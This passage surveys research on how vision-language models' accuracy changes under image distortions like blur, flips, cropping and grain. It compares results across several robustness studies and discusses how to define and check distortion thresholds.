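*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on 42 distortions at three strengths each, plus seven changes with no strength setting, such as mirroring. The weakest setting of glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered accuracy on MMBench, a general test, by 8.1 percentage points on average. The strongest reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points. Glass blur did less damage at each stronger setting.

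Flipping the pictures vertically lowered scores by 10.3 points, and flipping them horizontally lowered scores by 6.9. Part of the drop may come from the answer key, which stayed the same even for questions whose correct answer depends on left and right or up and down.

Saxena and colleagues count harmful flips, from right to wrong, separately from helpful ones, from wrong to right, because the two cancel out in the overall accuracy. They found substantially more harmful flips with distortions that move or resample pixels than with changes of colour or brightness. Helpful flips can outnumber harmful ones. On MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, Qwen3-VL-4B was slightly more accurate on average with distorted pictures than with clean ones. Its accuracy on that test was only 7 points higher with the pictures than without them, so it had little accuracy to lose when they were distorted.

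Rehman and Shafique raised the distortion in smaller steps, with rotations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees and four strengths each of blur, contrast loss and cropping. On a set of school chemistry questions, average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 43.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 85.1% to 80.3% for GPT-4.1 and from 87.2% to 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Most of the accuracies on clean pictures are multiples of 1/94, which suggests the set had only 94 questions. GPT-4.1's drop would then be between four and five questions.

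Rehman and Shafique also cropped each picture from one side, removing more each time. Several models' accuracy rose at first, perhaps because the removed part had been distracting, and then fell. On a harder set of chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got none right with the complete pictures but averaged 13.6% with the cropped ones. Rehman and Shafique got the same zero in repeated runs and did not settle on a cause.

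They combine the loss of accuracy with up to three other measures, such as how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, rather than looking for the angle at which answers start to change. The resulting index can't be converted back into degrees. The individual answers would be more useful, because a reliable change at one of the four angles sets an upper limit on that picture's flip threshold.

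Rosenfeld, Jung, Saxena and their colleagues also use fixed amounts or ranges. Hao and Floresca's breaking threshold for blurred medical images is the first blur level at which the rate of confident, correct answers falls to a set value. This is closer to the definition above, but it describes a whole test set rather than a single image.

Yousaf and colleagues search for the smallest combination of transformations. For BLIP, 74.6% of the solutions it settled on used only one. Changing the zoom alone accounted for 38.1% of all the violations found, shearing for 12.4% and rotation for 10.9%. One extra fish in BLIP's count was enough for a violation. Combinations mattered more for CLIP, where no single transformation moved a score by 5%.

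### Checking that the question can still be answered

Cropping away 80% of a diagram can remove the answer, and a model whose answer then changes hasn't made an avoidable mistake. Jawaid and colleagues checked for this before they queried any model. They generated pictures of 34 kinds of problem, such as gear trains and mazes, and added grain at three strengths. For each kind of problem, they looked at one scene without grain and at each strength, and judged whether a person could still find the information that the question asked for. They judged all 136 combinations readable. The test program would not run on any combination without a judgement and would have skipped any marked unreadable.

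This check is easy to run but weaker than the experiments with thousands of viewers described earlier. It uses one scene to represent all pictures of its kind, and another scene might have finer lines that disappear sooner.

The grain itself was well suited to a threshold search. Each picture kept the same random pattern at every level, and only its strength increased, so the strength was a true single parameter. Jawaid and colleagues used just three values and measured the accuracy of ten hosted models, including these three:

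| Model | Clean | Weak grain | Medium grain | Strong grain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |

Claude Opus 5 lost the most accuracy of the ten models and was one of four whose accuracy fell at every step, along with Claude Sonnet 5, Perplexity Sonar Pro and Inkling. The hosted models ran at their providers' default settings, which may include random sampling, so differences of a point or less could be variation between runs. Tan applied a stricter standard to Qwen2.5-VL-72B's street ratings on 12 qualities, comparing the shifts under 16 kinds of distortion with the variation from reordering the questions. At each distortion's most damaging strength, 119 of the 192 average shifts were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only nine exceeded the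 reordering variation. All nine occurred at the strongest setting, which was beyond anything Tan found in real street photographs.
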